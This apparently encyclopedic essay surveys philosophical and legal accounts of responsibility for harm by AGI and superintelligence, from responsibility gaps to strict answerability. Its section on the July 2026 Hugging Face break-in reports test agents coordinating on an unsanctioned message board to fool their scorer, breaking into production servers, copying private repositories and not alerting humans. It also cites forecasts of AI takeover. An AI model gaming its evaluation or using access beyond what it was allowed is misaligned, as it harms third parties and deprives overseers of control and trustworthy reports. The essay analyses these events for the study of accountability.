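# Moral and legal responsibility for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

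## What responsibility requires and what AGI would change

Moral and legal responsibility for artificial general intelligence concerns who, if anyone, should answer for what highly capable AI systems do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind. When a person or a company does harm, it is usually possible to find someone who had enough control over what happened, and knew enough about it, to take the blame or pay for the harm. Systems that work for days with little direction make that person harder to find, and some philosophers think that in certain cases no such person would exist.

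The concept of responsibility is fairly young. Janina Loh (2019), in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, traces the adjective "responsible" to thirteenth-century France but finds no systematic use of it until the start of the nineteenth century. Loh argues that the simpler notions of guilt and duty worked poorly once a long chain of people and offices stood between a decision and its result, as in the industrial revolution. AI systems add non-human links to that chain.

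### Four meanings of one word

Suppose a tile slides off the roof of a block of flats in a storm and breaks a pedestrian's arm. The question "Who or what was responsible?" could have any of four meanings, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

They might mean the cause. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the result about. The wind, the rusted nail and the pedestrian's choice of pavement all pass that test. Causal responsibility is easy to have and carries no blame. An AI system can have it, just as a storm can.

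A person can be responsible for a role before anything goes wrong, as a caretaker is for checking the roof every autumn. This responsibility can consist of tasks, moral duties or legal duties, and Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have only the tasks. They also say that a role fair to give somebody should be clearly described, suit the context, be within the person's ability to carry out, and not clash with their other duties. A caretaker with no ladder, for example, can't carry out the role of checking the roof. Porter and colleagues give the example of a driver who must take over instantly from a self-driving car, a role they say nobody can perform.

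Moral responsibility is narrower. A person is morally responsible when others can properly blame them, praise them or demand reasons from them because of what they did. If the caretaker noticed the loose tile in September and put the repair off until spring, the pedestrian has a fair complaint against the caretaker in particular. One form of moral responsibility is answerability, in which others may ask someone to give reasons for what happened. Loh treats answerability as part of what "responsibility" means, so the sun is "responsible" for melting candle wax only as a metaphor, because it cannot explain itself to anyone.

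Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or take punishment for harm. Someone can be liable without deserving blame, or the reverse. The owner of the flats may have to pay for the broken arm even if the caretaker did every inspection properly and the owner never saw the roof. A neighbour who watched the tile working loose for a month and told nobody may deserve a good deal of blame but owe nothing. Likewise, a company that compensates the victims of its AI system has dealt with its liability, but that does not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

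### Control, knowledge and Loh's five parts

Moral responsibility normally requires that an agent had enough control over what happened (the control condition) and knew, or could have been expected to know, what might happen (the knowledge condition). The caretaker would not meet the control condition if the owner had blocked access to the roof, or the knowledge condition if the tile would have looked sound to any competent inspector. But a caretaker who never checked the roof cannot plead ignorance, because checking it was part of the job.

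The second half of the knowledge condition, what someone could have been expected to know, matters a great deal for AI. Developers often cannot foresee exactly what a system will do, but they can quite often foresee the kind of thing it will do. Later disputes depend partly on how specific this foresight has to be.

Loh adds that a responsible agent needs autonomy, judgement and the ability to communicate. Loh takes autonomy to include awareness of consequences and context, personhood and some scope of influence, and judgement to include reflection, rationality and social practices such as promising and trust. Because people acquire these capacities over years and have them to different extents, Loh concludes that responsibility also comes in degrees. An AI system might have only some of these capacities. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be responsible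 for a harm but no one meets the conditions.

In Loh's analysis, a complete claim of responsibility has five parts: who is responsible, for what, to which authority, towards whom, and by which norms. Loh's example is a stolen book. The thief is responsible for the theft, to a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code. The thief may also have to answer to their own conscience, in which case the norms are moral. The party towards whom someone is responsible needs none of the capacities on Loh's list, and can even be an infant. The responsible party does need them, and most of the argument about AI concerns who or what can fill that role.

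### How near AGI and superintelligence are

The short definition of AGI leaves room for argument about when it has arrived, so forecasters use a stricter one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave 2047.

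Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects trouble much sooner. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, speaking in a personal capacity, he put the risk for the next year alone nearer to 10% than to 1%, and saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within that year unless the industry slows down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

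These forecasts differ more in date than in substance. The panel had to imagine an affordable system that is better than excellent professionals at all desk work, and a system could be dangerous well before it met that standard. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises a related point Christiano made in their interview, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Still, a gap of more than twenty years is a real disagreement, and Christiano is one researcher while the panel is a large group.

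Current AI capabilities give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. The most useful evidence concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Calling them agents here implies no moral or legal status. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it. It published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

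Forecasters have underestimated progress on this measure. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but a preview of one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the best model at the end of the year would succeed half the time on 24-hour software tasks. By early March a new model had scored around 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the test were long enough to separate the best models.

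Progress is more uneven on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A definition of AGI that covers "every occupation" could go unmet for a long time because models lack a single skill. The weakness also bears directly on responsibility, since Loh includes judgement among the relevant capacities. However, choosing a good research design is quite different from recognising that one ought not to do something.

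Nobody can confidently say when AGI will arrive, but lawmakers would be rash to leave it to a later generation. The AI agents of 2026 already make both conditions of responsibility harder to meet.

### What changes as systems become more capable

The most obvious change with AGI would be greater independence. Porter and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems reach goals without explicit instructions on how to do so, which already makes them less predictable than ordinary software. An agent working on a task for a week makes thousands of small decisions that nobody specified. The person who set the goal can start the work and perhaps stop it, but may learn what the agent did only afterwards.

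Opacity makes the knowledge condition harder to meet. Müller (2020) explains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even an expert typically does not know how a machine-learning system found a pattern in its data, or what the pattern is. This has improved a little since then because many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but that helps only while people can follow the reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who spoke at the same event as Christiano, compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

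The speed and number of AI agents also make them hard to supervise. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and someone who could supervise a single agent cannot read what a thousand of them are doing. If a human reviews an alarm the next morning, the review may come too late. Porter and colleagues describe an older difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many actors contribute to a result that it is hard to trace it fairly to any one of them. When large groups of AI agents are involved, most of those actors are not human.

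Finally, AI systems now help to build other AI systems. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic. If one system writes the code and designs the training for the next, the human developers know the new system second-hand. Patel reports that Christiano has some hope that AI systems will work out for themselves how to keep superintelligence under control. People who relied on that would be handing over part of the work that would let them claim they had been careful.

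Somebody still decides to train the model and to start it, but these changes put more distance between those decisions and the harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the event for METR from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

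The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

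About 1,200 agents took part in an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They put most of their effort into finding ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

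The agents' motives seem to have been petty. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wrote of wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 of wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 of helping other agents. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues had AI systems sort the transcripts and did not check the sorting closely. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Most of them already had the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI says that the whole attack did not improve scores.

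The transcripts also give some evidence of what the agents "knew", if that is the right word. Many described the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another held back from an action that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face machines. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did.

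Human responsibility is easier to assign in this case than in most. Discussions of AI harm usually distinguish between the developer, which builds a system, the deployer, which puts it into service, and the user, who gives it tasks. OpenAI filled all three roles, since it trained the model, set the tasks, and ran and supervised the test, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It also had direct control, because its staff could stop the runs and began stopping them on 19 July.

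What OpenAI knew is harder to establish. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents using the board and decided that the evaluation could continue, Axios reports. In early July, the company opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing, but OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the board or what the messages meant. OpenAI also found that one of its training runs had reinforced a habit of probing beyond the bounds of a task. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine the safeguards or the company's handling of the incident, so this part of the account rests largely on OpenAI's word.

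On that evidence, the company had most of the relevant information, but nobody in it seems to have combined it in time. The question of whether an organisation counts as knowing something in such a case is much older than AI.

OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed". The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted in Governance Intelligence, objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the system had followed its instructions. Cools is right about the safeguards, but his point about instructions does not fit what METR found. Each agent was told to use only the specified weakness, and the agents went to great lengths to get around that restriction. They may have treated requests from one another as instructions, but no person had written those requests.

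In Loh's terms, the party wronged is Hugging Face. The authorities include Alabama's attorney general, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general of other states, who have asked it to preserve internal documents, as Axios reports. The matter could be the attack, the weakened safeguards or the training that came before both, and each choice suggests a different answer about who is responsible.

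There are four main views on who would be responsible for harm caused by AGI. The first is that no one would be responsible for some harms, because no person had enough control and knowledge, and a machine cannot answer for anything. The second is that human responsibility is enough, because people chose the training, testing and safeguards and could have chosen differently. The third is that machines could themselves be responsible if they came to have capacities such as understanding, self-control and judgement. The fourth is that responsibility lies with the network of people, organisations and AI systems whose combined actions produced the outcome. Loh develops this approach under the name "responsibility networks".

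## The view that no one would be responsible

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea that learning machines could do harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts with an ordinary accident, in which a NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss and sees no great difficulty in that, since the technician did nothing wrong and society absorbs the cost.

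Now suppose the vehicle can learn. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and avoids stretches that look bad. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not direct it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

Matthias explains the difference through the operating manual. By setting out in the manual what a machine will do, the manufacturer hands control to the operator, along with responsibility. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not known to explode. Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps changing. Matthias imagines a lift that has learned the traffic patterns of an office tower and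 strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. Another example is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Such machines learn by trial and error, so their makers cannot remove all the errors without also preventing them from learning.

Matthias too quickly dismisses the reply that the lift's maker may know how often its lifts go wrong, even without knowing when. He answers that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That is true, but a drug company may know that one patient in ten thousand will have a fatal reaction without knowing which one, and people still fairly ask it to justify selling the drug. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

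### Sparrow's three candidates

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes a case that is hard to dismiss as bad luck. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft has no pilot.

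The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, or the aircraft may have learned to make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them in that case to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk, like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works only if the weapon is merely unreliable. If it really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions but do not determine them, and a court would be punishing the officer for a decision outside their control.

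The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a morally responsible agent must be open to punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer in a way that moves us. If we punished the machine and later found it innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet these conditions. In his view, any machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as grave as sending a human soldier.

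Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers make real decisions that their commanders do not control, but they are too young to answer for them. Things between simple tools and full moral agents can be independent enough to weaken the responsibility of whoever sent them, but not developed enough to carry it themselves. Sparrow also holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, out of respect for the enemy and because relatives deserve to know who killed their family member and why. Autonomous weapons would typically break that rule, so Sparrow concludes that armies should not use them. Matthias, by contrast, thought society could not realistically give up learning machines.

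Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously is too strong. A person who hires a killer shares responsibility for the murder, however freely the killer acts. A machine's independence excuses the people behind it only if it also deprives them of control or foresight.

### What AGI would do to the argument

With the details of lifts and bombers removed, the argument runs as follows:

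1. Some harms that AI systems do call for someone to answer for them.
2. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they meet the control and knowledge conditions.
3. For some of these harms, no person meets both.
4. The AI system cannot be morally responsible either.
5. So some harms call for someone to answer for them, and no one is responsible.

Even if responsibility does not require control and knowledge, there might still be no one responsible. Maximilian Kiener (2022), in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, points out that some philosophers base responsibility on what an action reveals about a person's character, judgement or regard for others. A driverless car could hit a pedestrian through bad luck, without revealing anything bad about the people who built or used it.

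AGI makes it more likely that no person meets both conditions. Matthias observed that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. His examples in 2004 were a cancer-screening program in a remote clinic and software running 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. AGI could both know more and work faster than its supervisors in most kinds of intellectual work. Kiener adds that foresight may have to be fairly specific, so knowing that autonomous cars "sometimes hit people" might not be enough. OpenAI could have predicted that some of its agents would try to cheat on impossible tasks, but predicting the break-in at Hugging Face would have required much more specific foresight.

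But greater ability could also give people more control. A system that understands what its user wants may produce the intended result more dependably than a crude one. Sparrow notes that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb. The user of an AGI might be quite sure what it will achieve but have no idea how. That could be enough control to make the user responsible for a harmful result, but not for harm caused by the method the AGI used.

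AGI most challenges the premise that the machine cannot be responsible. An AGI that could discuss the ethics of its choices and give reasons for them would look much more like an agent than a lift does. If it were a moral agent, which is a separate dispute, it could itself be responsible for the harm. The argument may therefore apply better to the systems that come shortly before AGI than to AGI itself. But if Sparrow is right that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, intelligence alone will not be enough, and even a superintelligence could be no more responsible for its actions than the child soldier.

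### Partial gaps

A responsibility gap can exist even when someone is to blame. Michael Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to assign and how much we strongly intuit is due. There is no gap when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, because nobody seriously thinks someone should be morally responsible for the storm.

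Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations. The system learns to shorten the average wait by repeatedly postponing one patient whose surgery would take all day, and after eleven weeks the patient dies. The system had passed every sensible test, and the delay appeared only in the last two weekly reports, which the manager did not read. The manager deserves some blame for that, but we would blame a human scheduler much more for knowingly putting the patient off for eleven weeks to improve an average. Say the death seems to call for ten units of blame and the manager's lapse accounts for three, which leaves a gap of seven. Nobody can measure blame this precisely, but the example shows how a gap can remain after an inquiry has found someone at fault. It also shows why people might be tempted to put all ten units on the manager.

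The figure of ten came from imagining a human in the system's place, which Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the "anthropomorphic mistake". If the system is not a moral agent, they argue, a young child is a better comparison, and nobody looks for missing blame when a young child does harm. They have a point, and it weakens the premise that the harm calls for more blame than people have earned. But if a hospital put a young child in charge of the surgery list, we would demand an explanation from the hospital. The comparison also fits less well as systems become more capable, since an AGI would be less like a child in most respects that matter for running a hospital.

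### Kinds of gap

When an AI system does harm, it can leave different kinds of responsibility gap, and a remedy for one may not close another. In 2016 the law scholar John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone punished but no one deserves it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability (in their sense, close to answerability), public accountability and active responsibility. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the real problem lies in the system's control over its own behaviour.

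| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | A deserving target for the wish to punish | A family wants someone punished for a death, but no one did wrong |
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | No driver, programmer or regulator could individually have predicted or prevented a car crash |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their own decision | A doctor cannot tell a patient how an AI system reached the diagnosis |
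| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A private contractor cannot or will not say why its software made errors in welfare payments |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is someone else's job |
| Control | Enough sensitivity to moral reasons, or a good imitation of it, in the system | Engineers have not prepared a self-driving car for unexpected conditions |

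The retribution gap concerns human psychology. Danaher argued that people are retributive by nature, so the wish to punish could persist even if philosophers settled who was responsible. Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), report a reply from Steven Kraaijeveld, who argues that these instincts are a poor guide to who deserves blame. If he is right, an unsatisfied wish to punish is no evidence that no one is responsible. The wish could still do damage, since people might look for a scapegoat, as Danaher also warned.

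Several of these gaps are older than AI. Da Silva retells a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a firm's three-member committee will cut pay to fund a safety measure only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Suppose each member says no to a different question. Every question then passes by two votes to one and the pay cut goes ahead, although every member would have opposed it. Angry employees can't easily single out anyone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject what they call the "fatalism" of Matthias and Sparrow, who treat the gap as new and intractable, and argue that AI worsens an old problem by adding opacity and more participants. Their concept of an active responsibility gap is especially useful because it applies before any harm occurs, when an organisation can still train its staff and make their duties clear.

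Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a control gap as a shortfall between the control a system actually has and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in their eyes may not, since the gap depends on whether the risk was acceptable. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for a machine than for a person. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They registered a reason to stop and did not act on it, so they had a control gap whether or not anyone is to blame.

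### What would be lost

Without a responsible person, victims would lose most directly, because they may have nobody who can properly apologise or explain, and compensation may be harder to get. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also expect designers and operators to take less care if they can regularly escape blame with a good excuse, and they fear that people would come to doubt whether anyone can put wrongs right. Oimann and Tollon think that failing to assign responsibility fairly would damage public trust in democracies. These predictions are plausible, but they concern different problems, which may need different remedies. A compensation fund, for example, could pay victims without restoring anyone's reason to be careful.

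Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) considers choices in which even the right action does serious harm, such as a doctor's choice between two dying patients when there is one intensive-care bed. As Da Silva summarises the argument, the doctor could deny that the choice is tragic, accept the burden of making it, or delegate it. Delegating to a colleague only moves the anguish to someone else. Delegating to a machine reduces the anguish, because the machine feels none, but only if nobody then insists on finding a person to blame for the result.

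Danaher's argument is persuasive for the intensive-care bed. It does not apply to Sparrow's bomber or the break-in at Hugging Face, where leaving the victims alone was a good alternative. Even in the intensive-care case, somebody should be able to explain why the hospital chose this machine and what rule the machine follows. The argument best supports giving up some blame.

Kiener draws a similar distinction when asking what would be bad about a "post-responsibility era", in which AI has greatly reduced human responsibility. Blame helps to defend shared values, but in some settings people might do better to overcome the desire to blame. Losing answerability could be worse, because on this view people owe one another explanations as equals, and the explanation comes before any verdict on blame. Sparrow's grieving relatives would still want to know why the soldiers died even if they did not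 want anyone imprisoned. An AGI could no doubt produce a fluent explanation, but the relatives might reasonably want one from somebody who could be ashamed of it. Strict moral answerability, a proposal that people should have to answer for some harms even when they are not at fault, is meant to preserve this part of responsibility.

### Whether the gaps are real

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call responsibility gaps incoherent. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone. The second premise is open to doubt, since a debtor with no money still seems to have a reason to repay. The argument also depends on defining a gap as a case where blame *is* fitting but no one can be blamed. Da Silva's definition requires only a strong intuition that more responsibility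 is due than our theories can assign, and people can coherently have intuitions that conflict with their theories.

If theory and intuition conflict, the theory may be wrong. Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute to a question the philosopher Peter Strawson raised in 1962, whether we hold people responsible because they already are or our practice of holding them responsible makes them so. They sorted seven authors by their answers. Those who believed in responsibility gaps all thought that responsibility depends first on capacities such as control. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who based responsibility on social practice and believed in a gap. They conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility and not in the technology, although they take no position on whether gaps exist.

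This diagnosis is useful, but seven authors are a small sample, and revising the theory creates problems. If practice alone determined who was responsible, a society that began to blame small children would make them blameworthy, which is absurd. Oimann and Tollon note that defenders of the practice-based view usually add that the blame must be fitting. Without that test, a public that routinely blamed chatbots would make them responsible, and AI companies would have a strong reason to encourage this. Da Silva mentions loosening the control condition instead. That would close some gaps by blaming people for things they could not have prevented, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

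Philosophers still disagree about what responsibility gaps are and whether they exist, even as they propose new ones in authorship, achievement and testimony, according to *Beyond Responsibility*, an April 2026 workshop at the German university FAU. Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), argues that the current concept is defective and that two narrower ones should replace it, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". In an abstract for the FAU workshop, Mecacci and Lotte van Elteren argue that working alongside an AI system can distort people's sense of control, so that they take too much or too little responsibility for the outcome.

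Matthias, like Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, accepts that an AI system could do serious harm without anyone deserving blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call such a case an accident, while Matthias would say that something is missing. They differ more over how often such cases occur, because Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think a careful search will often find an engineer, manufacturer or regulator who should have acted earlier.

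## The view that human responsibility is enough

A simple reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that even a clever machine is a tool, and people are responsible for what they do with their tools. Philosophers call this the instrumental view. The business ethicist Richard De George took this view in 2003, stating that only the people who build, program, run, own or manage a computer system can be morally responsible for its results.

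Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) defends De George without denying that learning machines may become impossible to predict. Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap arises "depends on human choices not technological complexity". For a gap to arise, people would have to release machines that no one can understand or control, and also accept that no one answers for those machines. They could do the first without the second. A city might allow driverless buses without understanding every turn they take, and still require the bus company to explain each crash.

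Johnson also thinks that Matthias and Sparrow treat technology as if it developed by a logic of its own. Funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all influence what engineers build, so technology could develop in several ways. Johnson cited a 2012 report suggesting that the US Department of Defense would focus less on making robots independent and more on having them support human decisions. The report was a poor guide to where AI was heading, since developers have gone on to build agents that work for days with little direction. But the developers chose to build those agents, which fits Johnson's main point that people's choices shape technology.

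Johnson and Merel Noorman (2017), in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, attribute part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". An engineer who calls a drone autonomous may mean only that it can land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot, while a philosopher who calls a person autonomous means something closer to free will. Anyone who mixes up the two meanings may conclude that the drone is responsible, or that its operators are less responsible. Johnson and Noorman quote with approval a rule that an agent's owner should assume responsibility for everything the agent might do on the owner's behalf.

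A society can always adopt such a rule, but Matthias was asking whether it would be fair. Johnson's answer relies on accountability, in which someone owes an explanation to a "forum", such as a court or the public, that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. People can set up these relationships for any technology. But doing so does not make blame fair, since a priest whose village made him accountable for the harvest would not deserve blame for a drought. Johnson is more convincing about the decision to release the machine. People who knowingly release something they cannot predict have control over that decision, and others can fairly ask them to justify it.

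### Tigard's denial of the gap

Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks that machines do not create a gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace a machine's harm to a human, that human is responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then no one is responsible, and it was a mistake to demand that somebody be.

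Tigard's argument does little to help anyone show that people *remain* responsible. Suppose a man dies after an AI system changes the dose of his medicine, and no one can trace the error to a person. If Tigard is right, the man's daughter is mistaken to demand a responsible person, but that would not refute Matthias's claim that nobody is responsible. Tigard's support for the instrumental view is also uncertain, since Danaher reports that Tigard thinks it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

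### Responsibility after control is lost

Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, question whether a person must stay in control of something they started in order to be responsible for it. In their example, someone with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure a few minutes later and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car at that moment, but knew that a seizure was possible, could weigh that risk against the wish to drive, and drove anyway. Lauwaert and Oimann therefore conclude that the driver is responsible.

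Lauwaert and Oimann treat a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and a person who rides in a driverless car alike. In their view, both know, or should have found out, what kinds of accident to expect, such as a dead civilian or an injured cyclist, even though they don't know when or where one will happen. They also use Sparrow's example of the child soldier against him. If an armed child kills civilians, they expect most people to hold the child's commanding officer responsible, even though the officer could no longer control what the child did.

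They concede that a soldier who fires because a defective drone has identified the wrong person is less responsible than one who chose the target unaided. They also concede that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

The concession about foresight matters a great deal for AGI, which could do harm of a kind that nobody foresaw. The epilepsy example also depends on the size of the risk. If doctors had put the chance of a seizure at one in a million, most of us would feel sorry for the driver as well as the cyclist. Lauwaert and Oimann show that losing control is not in itself an excuse. Their claim that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it is less convincing, because every motorist takes a small risk of killing someone and we do not blame every motorist who does kill someone.

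Vincenzo Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, locates human control in the act of starting a machine. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to do this, because they were executing a program that allowed them to adapt. He then imagines a factory that more closely resembles AGI because it can make any object, but a person must still press the button and say what to make.

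Calderonio considers several objections. One is that people also respond to outside triggers, but he replies that someone woken by an alarm clock can choose to stay in bed. A programmer could add code that makes a system refuse orders at random, but Calderonio thinks the refusal would express the programmer's will, not the machine's. Sparrow compared programmers to parents whose children have left home. Calderonio replies that children stop depending on their parents, whereas an AI system needs human input every time it operates. He concludes that the commander who launches an autonomous weapon does have control, exercised entirely in the decision to launch.

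But a person can start something without being able to control it. Someone who drops a match in a dry forest loses control of the fire almost at once. How much we blame them depends on what they knew about the forest, which brings back the problem of foresight. It is also becoming harder to identify the human act that starts an AI system. One program can start another on a timer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted partly on messages from other agents. Calderonio could trace all of this to the people who launched the test, but they were hardly deciding to attack Hugging Face when they launched it.

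He admits that his argument would fail if someone invented a system that needed no activation. He also admits that ordinary ideas of intent, fault and causation fit badly when the harm comes months or years after the button is pressed. He says in one place that the argument closes the responsibility gap and in another that it narrows it, which is the more defensible claim.

### Kiener's strict moral answerability

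An engineer who tested everything properly may deserve no blame for an accident. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the engineer can still be morally responsible, in the sense of having to answer for it. His condition has two parts. A person is morally answerable for a harm if:

1. they caused it, and
2. they already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so people might also be answerable on other grounds. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require fault.

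Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child. He was careful and could not have foreseen the accident, but he caused the death, and like all drivers he had a duty to guard against hitting people. Kiener thinks the parents can therefore demand an answer. The driver should explain what happened from his side, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. He might need to say little more than that he did his best and failed. Even if the parents already know he was careful, they are entitled to hear it from him.

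Other theorists of answerability disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. The driver does not endorse any reason for hitting the child, and nothing about his driving needs correcting, so on Shoemaker's view he has nothing to answer for.

Kiener starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. Suppose a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach today but does not go. The parent now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to the children in some other way or at least apologising. Gardner thinks this is true even if the parent was justified in not going. Kiener adds that anyone who dismissed such leftover reasons would not be taking themselves seriously as a moral agent.

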